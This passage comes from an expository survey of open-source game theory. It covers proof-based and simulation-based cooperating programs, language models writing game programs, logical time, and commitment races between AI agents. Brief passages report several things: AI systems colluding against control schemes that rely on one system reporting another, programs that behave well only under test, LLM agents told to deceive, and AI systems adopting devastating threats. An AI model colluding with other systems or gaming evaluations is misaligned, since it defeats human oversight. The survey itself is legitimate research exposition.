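Their *PrudentBot* corrects this by adding a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof uses an extra axiom, that the original axioms are consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot defects against a constant defector only when its proof search fails, and the original axioms can't prove that the search fails. PrudentBot cooperates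 with itself and with FairBot but exploits programs that always cooperate, which makes it similar to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards or punishes any given feature of the code. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects. They think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory way to exclude them when defining the best program.

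### Proofs of limited length

A computer cannot search through infinitely many proofs before giving up, so Critch and colleagues study programs that look only for proofs of up to *k* characters. Their version of FairBot is called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and their version of RaifBot is CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection".

The limit can change what a program does. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof about that program is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof that the program defects, so it defects too.

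Two DUPOCs with a large limit *k* cooperate, and two CUPODs defect. The cooperation is surprising because Ann's program seems to need a proof that Ben's finds a proof that hers finds a proof, and so on, which would not fit within any limit. But a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch had published in 2019, shows that a short enough proof exists once *k* is large.

Critch and colleagues did not know what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC produces CUPOD. In the proof system they use, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a program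 that defects against it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

They checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, but some pairings still depend on an open question in logic. In these pairings, one program acts because its search has failed, and the other has to prove, within its own limit, that the search failed. The proof that a search of *k* characters fails may need more than *k* characters, and nobody knows in general how many more.

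Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

### Simulating the other program with a chance of stopping

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returned to simulation, with a small change that ends the regress. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its action. This is often called *grounding*, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without running the other.

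Suppose both players submit this program. Ann's may run Ben's, which may run Ann's, and so on, but each program in the chain has a chance *e* of stopping. The chance that the chain is longer than *n* programs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The chain contains 1/*e* programs on average, or 100 if *e* is 1 percent. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies its move, and so on back to the start, so the two players' programs always cooperate.

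A program that always defects against this one gets 4 when the other program cooperates unprompted, which happens with probability *e*, and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 4*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 3*e*, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation whenever *e* is below two thirds.

Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. Suppose Ben submits the grounded program, and Ann submits one that cooperates with it with probability *p*. Ben's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. In this game, Ben's cooperation is worth 3 to Ann, and her own defection adds 1. Her average payoff is therefore

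3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*p*.

If *e* is below two thirds, this rises with *p* and reaches 3 when she always cooperates. Two grounded programs are therefore in equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds. He shows that many strategies for repeated two-player games can become programs for a single game in the same way.

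A player who uses simulation can also cooperate with one who uses proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that if one player submits the grounded program and the other submits a FairBot, both cooperate and neither gains by switching to a different program.

The table shows each program's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rewritten copy behaves the same as the original but has slightly different code.

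| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Grounded program | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 − *e* |

These programs also resolve the waiting deadlock in Trip. Two FairBots that each go if they can prove the other goes will both go, and neither ever risks travelling alone. Two grounded programs also both go. Their small chance of going unprompted ends the waiting, as Ann's departure on the fourth morning did for the travellers, but here the unprompted departure happens only inside a simulation. If Ben's program always waits, Ann's grounded program sends her alone with probability *e*, so she loses *e* on average.

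Chicken is harder. If both drivers submit a program that swerves with probability *e* and otherwise copies the other, they both swerve and get 3 each. This is an equilibrium if *e* is at most one half. But, as with smart contracts, a driver who expects the other's program to give way does better with "always go straight". Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems, since programs like theirs turn a game into a new bargaining or coordination problem but don't solve that new problem. Later authors have tried to make such clashes less harmful by letting programs renegotiate.

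### Three or more players

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the regress can return. Each simulation leads to 2(1 − *e*) more on average. If *e* is below one half, that average exceeds one, and the number of simulations can keep growing.

Simulating one opponent picked at random keeps the number of simulations down but loses information. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 has to punish whichever of the other two players defects first. If player 2 defects in a simulation run by player 1's program, the result doesn't show whether player 2 started it or was punishing player 3.

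In their solution, each program first draws a random number of imaginary earlier rounds, then simulates every player in each round in order. It controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so each of them is placed in an earlier round and has fewer rounds to simulate. The process therefore ends, and each program has the whole history instead of only the last move. When *e* is small, the programs repeat the same simulations so often that the average running time is infinite, but storing the results makes it finite.

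Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for programs that can all read the same sequence of random numbers. These programs can support any payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff.

Without shared random numbers, this no longer holds. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, so the other two could deter a thief if both hired one. But suppose one pirate's program makes him run off with probability three quarters. The other two pirates' programs simulate it with separate random numbers, so each detects the theft only three quarters of the time, and often they don't both hire lawyers. The thief gets more than 10 on average whatever punishment they use. Cooper and colleagues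 prove that no other program based on simulation can recover the full folk theorem without shared random numbers. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, Cooper and colleagues' programs still support every outcome that gives each player more than the minimax payoff.

### Seeing only how similar the other program is

Programs may not need to read each other's code in full. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program instead sees a single number that measures how different the two programs are.

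In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold for their program. Each program receives a number, which is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The program cooperates if this number is no higher than its own threshold. If both players submit a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose Ann lowers her threshold slightly, to 1 − *d*. Her program now cooperates with probability 1 − 2*d*, because she lowered the threshold and also made the programs less alike. Ben's cooperates with probability 1 − *d*. She gains 2*d* by defecting more often but loses 3*d* because Ben's program does too, so her payoff falls from 3 to 3 − *d*. Raising her threshold also makes the programs less alike and gains her nothing. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium. Two thresholds of zero or less are also an equilibrium,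 in which both programs always defect.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove another folk theorem. Any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference, though the measure may have to be an odd one. In symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to both payoffs, the best equilibrium under more natural measures gives both players the same payoff. A similarity signal can therefore narrow the choice of equilibrium, whereas full access to the code does not.

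They also trained neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation pays −1 and full defection pays −5. The two networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In 26 runs from random settings, the networks generally ended in mutual defection and never reached a cooperative equilibrium. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but they partly unlearned this cooperation when they trained against each other.

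*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players who adjust numerical settings instead of writing code, with each player's behaviour depending on both players' settings. It calculates how strong this dependence must be before a player who tries only to raise their own payoff starts to move towards cooperation. With the payoffs used for Ann and Ben, Ann gains by moving towards cooperation if the move changes Ben's behaviour more than a third as much as it changes hers. In the threshold example, it changes his half as much, so she gains.

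Partial information about the other program helps only if it reveals changes in behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without the other program noticing, equilibria in which neither player randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game. If a program is inspected by testing it on sample cases, and it can tell the tests from the real game, its author can make it behave well in the tests and defect afterwards.

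Duclaux and colleagues also measured the effect of transparency in a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. When programs could read each other in full, the game had equilibria with full cooperation, with full defection, and with cooperation about 61 percent of the time. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common, and all of them ended in full cooperation. Less transparency led to less cooperation, with a few exceptions at low levels of transparency. They see the results as a warning, because some methods for controlling AI systems rely on one system reporting another's misbehaviour, and cooperation between those systems would be collusion.

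### Language models that write the programs

The programs above are short, and researchers wrote most of them by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can understand and write such programs.

The researchers began with 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read the code of each one and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The researchers also removed comments and replaced names, so that a model could not rely on a label such as "tit for tat". The table gives the share of correct predictions. The researchers told every model to think step by step except o4-mini, which reasons before answering by default.

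| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. They did worse on strategies that make random choices. The test was easier than predicting a program that reads its opponent, because the opponent always did the same thing.

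In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages, and at every stage the agents submitted new programs that played ten rounds. Before rewriting its program, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, including coins that belong to the other player.

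The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not earn much more than those opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat. Programs analysed the opponent's code most at the first stage. After that, the agents mainly adapted to what they had seen the opponent do, and only about 10 percent of new programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

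Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kind of agent would spread if agents copied more successful ones. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. Since the agents met repeatedly, they could have learned to cooperate without reading any code, so the experiment does not show how much reading the code contributed.

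In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had language models take turns rewriting their programs. Each model read the other's code, wrote the best response it could find, and improved it using the resulting payoffs and tests for programming errors. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents move around a grid to collect food together. Players in these games gain by working together, as they do in Trip. The experiments did not include Chicken, where each model would want the other's program to give way.

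## Who comes first when both sides reason about each other, 2018 to 2024

Since 2018, some decision theorists have ordered the decisions of agents that predict each other by *logical time* rather than clock time. One decision comes later than another in logical time if it depends on reasoning about that other decision. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the boxes before Ann chooses, but he moves second in logical time because what he puts in them depends on what he expects her to choose.

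For example, a chess player might think of moving her bishop, play out the game in her head, find that she would lose, and leave the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on how the imagined game ended, so it is logically later than that game, even though the game was never played.

An agent that predicts its opponent therefore in effect moves after it, and two agents that predict each other compete to move last. Moving last helps in Matching Pennies, where the second mover wins, but hurts in Chicken, where a driver who foresees that the other will go straight can only swerve. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes updateless agents as deciding before everyone else in logical time, which lets them bully agents that respond to what they foresee. Two updateless agents have no such advantage over each other, since each chooses a policy before looking at the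 other's.

Logical time can be defined more exactly with a program that proves theorems in order, from the shortest proof to the longest. One fact is earlier than another if the program proves it sooner. But suppose a predictor uses stronger axioms than the agent it predicts, and so finds a short proof of something the agent reaches only after long reasoning. By the agent's axioms, the prediction is already finished and nothing can influence it. An outsider with the stronger axioms can see that the agent would do better by acting as if its choice controlled the prediction.

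The loop disappears if the early predictor only estimates the agent's decision instead of running the whole calculation. The predictor loses some accuracy this way, but it can still be right nearly always by studying similar agents in similar situations. The agent's actual decision then always adds a little information, so it comes after the prediction.

### Imagined rounds

Logical time also turns every game into a repeated one. To forecast a game she will play only once, Ann can look at simpler versions of it, including the same game between versions of her and Ben who have had less time to think. These serve as earlier rounds, so she can play tit for tat even though there is only one real round.

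*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* finds the same pattern in FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. One way to calculate what FairBot does is to go round by round, counting a statement as provable if it has held in every earlier round. FairBot then cooperates in the first round, because there are no earlier rounds to check, and keeps cooperating until the other program defects. After that, it never cooperates again. In repeated games, this strategy is called grim trigger.

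Repetition makes cooperation possible, but by the folk theorem it also allows an enormous range of other equilibria, including some where both players almost always defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma has in effect become a stag hunt like Trip, and the players still need a way to reach the better equilibrium. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that they can find it only by learning from experience, real or imagined. This is awkward for agents that choose a policy before they learn anything.

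The people who introduced logical time offered it as an aid to intuition and warned against taking it too seriously. *Saving Time* (2021), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that nobody understands where such an ordering would come from or how an agent could learn it. Two agents also may not share the same ordering. For example, a hitchhiker might try to convince the driver that she has learned from imagined rides in which she failed to pay and died in the desert, but this works only if he has imagined the same rides.

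### Loops

Game theory traditionally has two kinds of move order, simultaneous and sequential. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* identifies four ways information can flow between two decisions.

| Information flows | Move order | In Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither way | Simultaneous | Neither driver knows what the other will do |
| From Ann to Ben | Ann first | Ben sees that Ann's wheel is locked |
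| From Ben to Ann | Ben first | Ann sees that Ben's wheel is locked |
| Both ways | A loop | Each driver's program reads the other's |

A loop differs from a Nash equilibrium, although both are fixed points. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann would not want to change her action if she found out what Ben was doing. In a loop, she already knows what Ben is doing and chooses her action in response, which is how two FairBots can both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

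MIRI suggests resolving such loops by separating a decision from a rougher description of it. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would come before the two programs run. In Newcomb's problem, a simplified model of Ann's choice would come before the boxes are filled, and her actual choice would come after. This order conflicts with standard diagrams of cause and effect, in which a rough description is an effect of the detailed facts because it is calculated from them.

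Some loops have no consistent outcome. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) compares them to the time traveller who kills his own grandfather, and accepts only outcomes that would still happen if everyone had foreseen them. Suppose Ann moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma. She cannot foresee that she will cooperate and Ben will then exploit her, because foreseeing it would make her defect.

In Matching Pennies, any definite prediction defeats itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this by letting the predictor answer at random. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer alone. Theirs takes a program and a number *p*, and answers yes if the program's probability of returning 1 is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. The program may consult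 the same oracle.

Take a program that asks whether it will return 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite of what it hears.

- If it returned 1 more than half the time, the answer would always be yes, and it would always return 0.
- If it returned 1 less than half the time, the answer would always be no, and it would always return 1.

Only a probability of one half is consistent, and the oracle produces it by answering yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all programs at once, as long as each program is sure to finish and return 0 or 1.

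Ann can use the oracle to play Chicken. She scales her payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and writes a program that returns 1 with a probability of one half plus half the advantage of going straight over swerving. If Ben goes straight with probability *q*, the program returns 1 with probability 0.625 − 0.25*q*, which is above one half when *q* is below one half. Ann asks the oracle whether the program's probability of returning 1 is above one half, and goes straight if the answer is yes. Ben does the same.

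Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. In Matching Pennies, both players toss fair coins. In Chicken, only Ann goes straight under one oracle, only Ben does under a second, and each goes straight half the time under a third. The choice of oracle therefore replaces the question of who goes first. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) objects that this choice is arbitrary and that all the agents must make the same one. If Ann relied on the first oracle and Ben on the second, they would crash.

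### Levels of reacting

*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* (2021) tries to restore a move order by arranging strategies in levels, extending the idea behind Howard's metagames. At each level from the second up, a player sees the other's strategy from one level below the current one and chooses their own strategy from two levels below it.

| Level | The player looks at | The player chooses | Against an opponent one level down in Chicken |
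|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An action | – |
| 1 | The other's action | An action | Swerve if the other goes straight, and otherwise go straight |
| 2 | How the other reacts to actions | An action | Go straight, because the other will swerve |
| 3 | How the other chooses actions | A way of reacting | "Always go straight", so that the other swerves |
| 4 | How the other chooses ways of reacting | A way of choosing actions | "Go straight however the other reacts", so that threats are useless |

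Suppose Ben is at level 3 and Ann at level 2. Ben sees that Ann picks her action by working out how he will react to it, so he adopts the rule "always go straight". Ann sees this rule and swerves, and Ben goes straight. Whenever one player is exactly one level above the other, this kind of reasoning ends with an action for each player. If the higher driver is at level 2 or above, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. A level 1 driver has no such advantage over someone who acts blindly, and must swerve if that person goes straight.

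People reason at these levels without noticing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ben's binding promise to match Ann is a level 3 strategy. If the game included a bomb that ruins both players, he could also use a level 3 strategy to threaten her, by committing to defect whatever she does and to set off the bomb unless she cooperates. Someone who resolves never to give in to threats, so that nobody will bother to make them, is reasoning at level 4.

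The scheme fails when the players are equals. If both drivers are at level 2, each goes straight, expecting the other to react, and they crash. One could give each driver both a level 2 and a level 1 strategy, but then Ann wins if her level 2 strategy is paired with Ben's level 1 strategy, and Ben wins if the levels are swapped. The scheme has no rule for choosing between these pairings.

Telling each agent to find out the other's level and go one higher does not help. Ann then needs to know Ben's level before she can choose hers, and Ben needs to know Ann's before he can choose his, so neither ever stops calculating. Equals in this hierarchy can therefore end up in a commitment collision or a waiting deadlock, depending on how they try to get ahead.

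Adding a third player creates the same problem even when one player is at a higher level than the others. After the highest player has chosen, the other two still have to reason about each other at the same level.

### Metathreats

An older proposal avoids the problem by letting equals react to each other repeatedly. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) looked for a general principle that would lead players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they can read each other's code. If players can submit any program, poor outcomes can persist. For example, a version of CliqueBot could cooperate half the time with an exact copy and always defect against anything else. Two copies would get 2 each on average, although they could have had 3, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 1.

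Kosoy attributes this outcome to an endless series of threats. Each player threatens to defect unless the other cooperates exactly half the time, threatens to defect unless the other makes that same threat, and so on. If the series ended, nobody would have a reason to make the last threat, and without it the one before would lose its purpose too. The *metathreat hierarchy* therefore stops at a chosen level.

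At level 1, each player submits a rule that gives their next action, possibly at random, for each action of the other. Applying both rules repeatedly produces a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Kosoy allows only rules in which at least one action has a nonzero chance of following every action of the other player. With any two such rules, the chain approaches the same long-run pattern, its *stationary distribution*, from every starting point. Each player's payoff is their average over that pattern. At level 2, the players submit rules for reacting to level 1 rules, and a similar chain selects the level 1 rules they play.

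The restriction excludes "I will go if you go", because under that rule Ann has no action that she could take whether or not Ben went. She can instead submit "go if Ben went, and otherwise go one time in a hundred". If Ben does the same, they will eventually travel together from any starting position, and will then keep doing so. This works although they are equals and started at home.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kosoy believes that mutual cooperation is the only outcome at level 1. The players reach it by adopting rules under which they always answer cooperation with cooperation and very occasionally forgive a defection. Both players always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium, so Kosoy adds a stability test. Players choose each rule with a probability proportional to e^(*u*/*T*), where *u* is the rule's expected payoff and *T* measures how careless the players are. *T* then shrinks towards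 zero. Constant defection should fail this test, because some other rules do just as well against a defector and better against everyone else.

Kosoy gives no proof of this and says it depends on the size of the payoffs. If taking turns at exploiting each other paid more than steady cooperation, both players would want to cooperate less often. It also remained open whether the outcomes are always Pareto-optimal and whether they stop changing as the number of levels grows.

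Even a favourable answer would leave the drivers in Chicken with a choice between equilibria. If both drivers follow rules that copy swerving and occasionally swerve unprompted, both end up swerving. Neither gains by going straight a fraction *p* of the time, because a near-perfect copier would go straight equally often, and the average payoff would be about (1 − *p*)(3 + 2*p*), which is highest when *p* is zero. But "always go straight" against "always swerve" is also a Nash equilibrium, and its outcome is Pareto-optimal, as is the outcome where both swerve.

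*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* says that the metathreat hierarchy handles players who are equals and copes better with three or more players. It adds that the players' actions will generally be correlated, as if they could all see the same coin tosses, and that little else is known about the approach.

### Beliefs that fit each other

Another version from 2021 replaces the long-run pattern with a fixed point of the agents' beliefs. Each agent starts with a belief about what the other will be at the level below and chooses what to be at that level in response. When two agents at the same level meet, the method finds a pair of beliefs such that each agent's belief about the other is correct, given how the other responds to its own belief. It then draws a pair of lower-level strategies from these beliefs and repeats the procedure until only actions are left. At the lowest level, two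 agents that choose best responses reach a Nash equilibrium.

If several pairs of beliefs fit, the method uses each player's lowest payoff across those pairs. In Chicken, two best responders have three such pairs, which give Ann payoffs of 4, 1 and 2, so the method guarantees her 1. It guarantees Ben 1 for the same reason, although no pair gives both of them 1. These guarantees are minimum payoffs and don't predict what will happen.

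Higher levels can also leave equally matched agents worse off. Suppose Ann commits to cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma 0.4 times as often as Ben does. If Ben cooperates with probability *q*, his expected payoff is 3 × 0.4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 0.2*q*, so he does best by always cooperating. Ann then cooperates 40 percent of the time and gets 3.6, while Ben gets 1.2. But if Ben makes the same commitment, each must cooperate 0.4 times as often as the other. That is possible only if neither ever cooperates, so they get 1 each.

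This version was a sketch. It did not prove that suitable fixed points exist at every level, which depends on how one defines the space of beliefs and on whether a small change in an agent's beliefs can make its answer jump. It also suggested that one could build an agent of infinite level, with no level above it, but did not construct one.

### Learning what the other will do

The oracle has led to firmer results about agents that start out uncertain and learn to predict each other. A player who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability can learn Ben's strategy only if she gave some chance at the start to his using it, a condition economists call a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to guarantee when both players are learning, because Ben's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about hers and may be too complicated to be among the strategies she considered.

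*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case in which each player's best response is among the strategies the players consider. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some date, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. If Ann expects Ben to stop cooperating on a certain date, her best response is to stop one round earlier, which is also one of the strategies considered. Most sets of strategies do not contain the best responses to their own members.

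Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a list that contains every strategy a computer can follow, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the list. They prove that players who learn from it come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know the rules of the game at first. Players who don't know the rules must act at each stage as if one hypothesis, drawn at random from their current beliefs, were true. A computer can approximate these strategies ever more closely but can never determine how close it has come. The theorem does not establish which equilibrium two drivers playing Chicken will reach.

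Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the same kind of oracle for agents that predict their own actions and everyone else's. Each agent starts by giving simpler descriptions of the world a higher probability. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so each agent expects others to resemble it and treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach a state in which each does what is approximately best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely the others resemble it.

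Agents like these can cooperate with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they may also find Chicken easier. If Ann thinks that Ben's choice matches hers with probability *r*, swerving is worth 1 + 2*r* to her and going straight is worth 4 − 4*r*, so she swerves when *r* is above one half. If Ben reasons the same way and also swerves, both get 3. But each acts on a private estimate of *r*, and if Ben's is below one half, he goes straight while she swerves.

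*Infra-Bayesian haggling* does without an oracle and lets agents bargain through repeated play. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave. It adopts the one that offers it the highest payoff, acts on it until events contradict it, and then adopts the best one left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents begin by defecting, since each hopes that the other will cooperate anyway. As these hopes fail, both lower their demands. To start cooperating at the same moment, they rely on hypotheses that work like passwords, such as "if I make these five moves, the other will cooperate from then on".

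*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that an agent whose list of hypotheses includes a true one will, in the long run, get at least the payoff that hypothesis guarantees. It conjectures, but does not prove, that when two such agents interact, either they end up close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or one settles for what it can guarantee itself while the other takes advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both will probably defect if one lowers its demands much faster than the other.

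## Commitment races and whether updateless choice ends them, 2019 to 2026

In Chicken, a driver who predicts the other and adapts ends up swerving. Daniel Kokotajlo argued from this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that many AI agents will hurry to commit themselves before they have thought enough, and that their commitments may clash.

His argument concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. If Ben has locked his steering wheel, such an agent just compares swerving with crashing, even though he locked it to exploit her. The argument has four steps.

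1. Ann gives in to a commitment she learns of whenever resisting would cost her more. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards.
2. She also makes threats against anyone she expects to give in without retaliating, so she is a bully too.
3. When two such agents meet, the one who commits first can largely control the other. Each therefore gains by committing early, when it knows less.
4. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may choose incompatible commitments, which leaves both worse off.

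"First" here means first in logical time, because at any stage of her thinking Ann gives in to the commitments she has learned of by then. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so she also has a reason to do that early.

Suppose Ann can find out what Ben will do before she chooses. If he knows that she will look and then adapt, he goes straight, so she swerves and gets 1. If she locks her wheel without looking, and he looks and adapts, he swerves and she gets 4. She therefore gets 3 less by looking. Ben can reason the same way, and if both lock their wheels without looking, they crash.

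Concern for reputation often keeps agents from giving in to threats. Even a child who cares only about consequences won't hand over lunch money if that would invite more bullying. But Kokotajlo thinks that reputation may matter too little when the stakes are high, and by the folk theorem, even repeated games can have very unequal equilibria.

### Two standards of fairness

An agent might try to avoid conflict by committing only to resist bullies. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems do this after thinking briefly about game theory. Each alters itself to punish unfair demands heavily, but they measure fairness differently. One uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

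Suppose, for example, that the systems must divide 12 units of a resource, and that system A could use all 12 but system B could use only 6. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 8 and B 4, two thirds of what each could use. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they demand 14 units in total. Each then punishes the other for bullying, although neither asked for more than it thought fair.

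Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, and Kokotajlo gives five reasons not to rely on this for advanced AI.

- An AI system could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, whereas people can't usually bind themselves to lifelong revenge at will.
- Other agents could verify the commitment more easily.
- Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against.
- Reputation may restrain them less, because their threats can do more damage and they may not expect to meet powerful rivals who would exploit weakness.
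- People do sometimes carry out brutal threats, especially where there is no government, and AI developers should aim for something better.

These reasons for concern do not show how often races would happen. Kokotajlo did not think disaster was the default outcome, and he was not certain the problem was big. He had once resolved to be updateless himself and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

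### Refusing to reward the first mover

One reader of the post objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it. Ben can wear a blindfold, and if both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to remove the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is much like a commitment, because the wearer acts on prior beliefs and hopes that the other driver will notice and adapt. Two blindfolded drivers are again playing the simultaneous game and can still crash.

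Yudkowsky disputed the first step of the argument. He thinks races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when a rival seems committed. If someone demands $6 of $10 and he considers $5 fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. Committing earlier doesn't change this. He had once doubted that perfectly rational agents must defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommended the same doubt about this argument, especially its conclusion that the agent with less computing power should win.

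Suppose Ben moves first in Chicken, Ann sees his move, and she considers it fair for both to swerve. Following Yudkowsky, she swerves if Ben does. If he goes straight, she goes straight slightly more than a quarter of the time. Ben then averages slightly less than 3 by going straight and gets exactly 3 by swerving. The table gives Ann's approximate payoff from this policy and from two others.

| Ann's policy | Ben predicts it and does what is best for him | Ben goes straight regardless |
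|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite of what Ben does | 1 | 1 |
| Yudkowsky's policy | 3 | 0.75 |
| Always go straight | 4 | 0 |

Ann does better with Yudkowsky's policy than by doing the opposite of Ben, unless the chance that Ben goes straight regardless is above eight ninths. She therefore has good reason not to be a pushover. But if that chance is below four sevenths, she does better still by always going straight. The calculation that gives her a reason to resist bullying can also give her a reason to bully, and if both drivers follow it, they crash. They need some other reason to prefer Yudkowsky's fair policy.

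Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theory, pressed this point in the discussion. He argued that Ben could check which standard of fairness Ann uses and punish her more the further it is from his own, which gives her a reason to adopt his. Yudkowsky answered that he expects sufficiently intelligent agents to play so that neither gains by being more sophisticated than the other. Soto replied that this is itself a standard of fairness, which other agents may not share.

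Refusing to give in can also be disastrous when a threat is no longer a calculated move. In an example the philosopher Derek Parfit gave in 1984, two people live on an island, and one of them, who always carries out his threats, uses the threat of a bomb to make the other work for him. She frees herself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, so that he no longer gains by threatening her. Then he forgets about the change and demands a coconut. She refuses, and he blows them both up. Parfit thought it was rational for her to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. He also remarked that the man could have prevented her escape by threatening in advance to ignore any such change in her.

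### Doubts that a simple theory is enough

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but worried that the AI systems people actually build might not. Under standard accounts of rationality, including causal and evidential decision theory, an agent should adapt to commitments it cannot change. Developers might build a system on such an account, or a system might learn to adapt this way early on and be caught in a race before it could improve itself.

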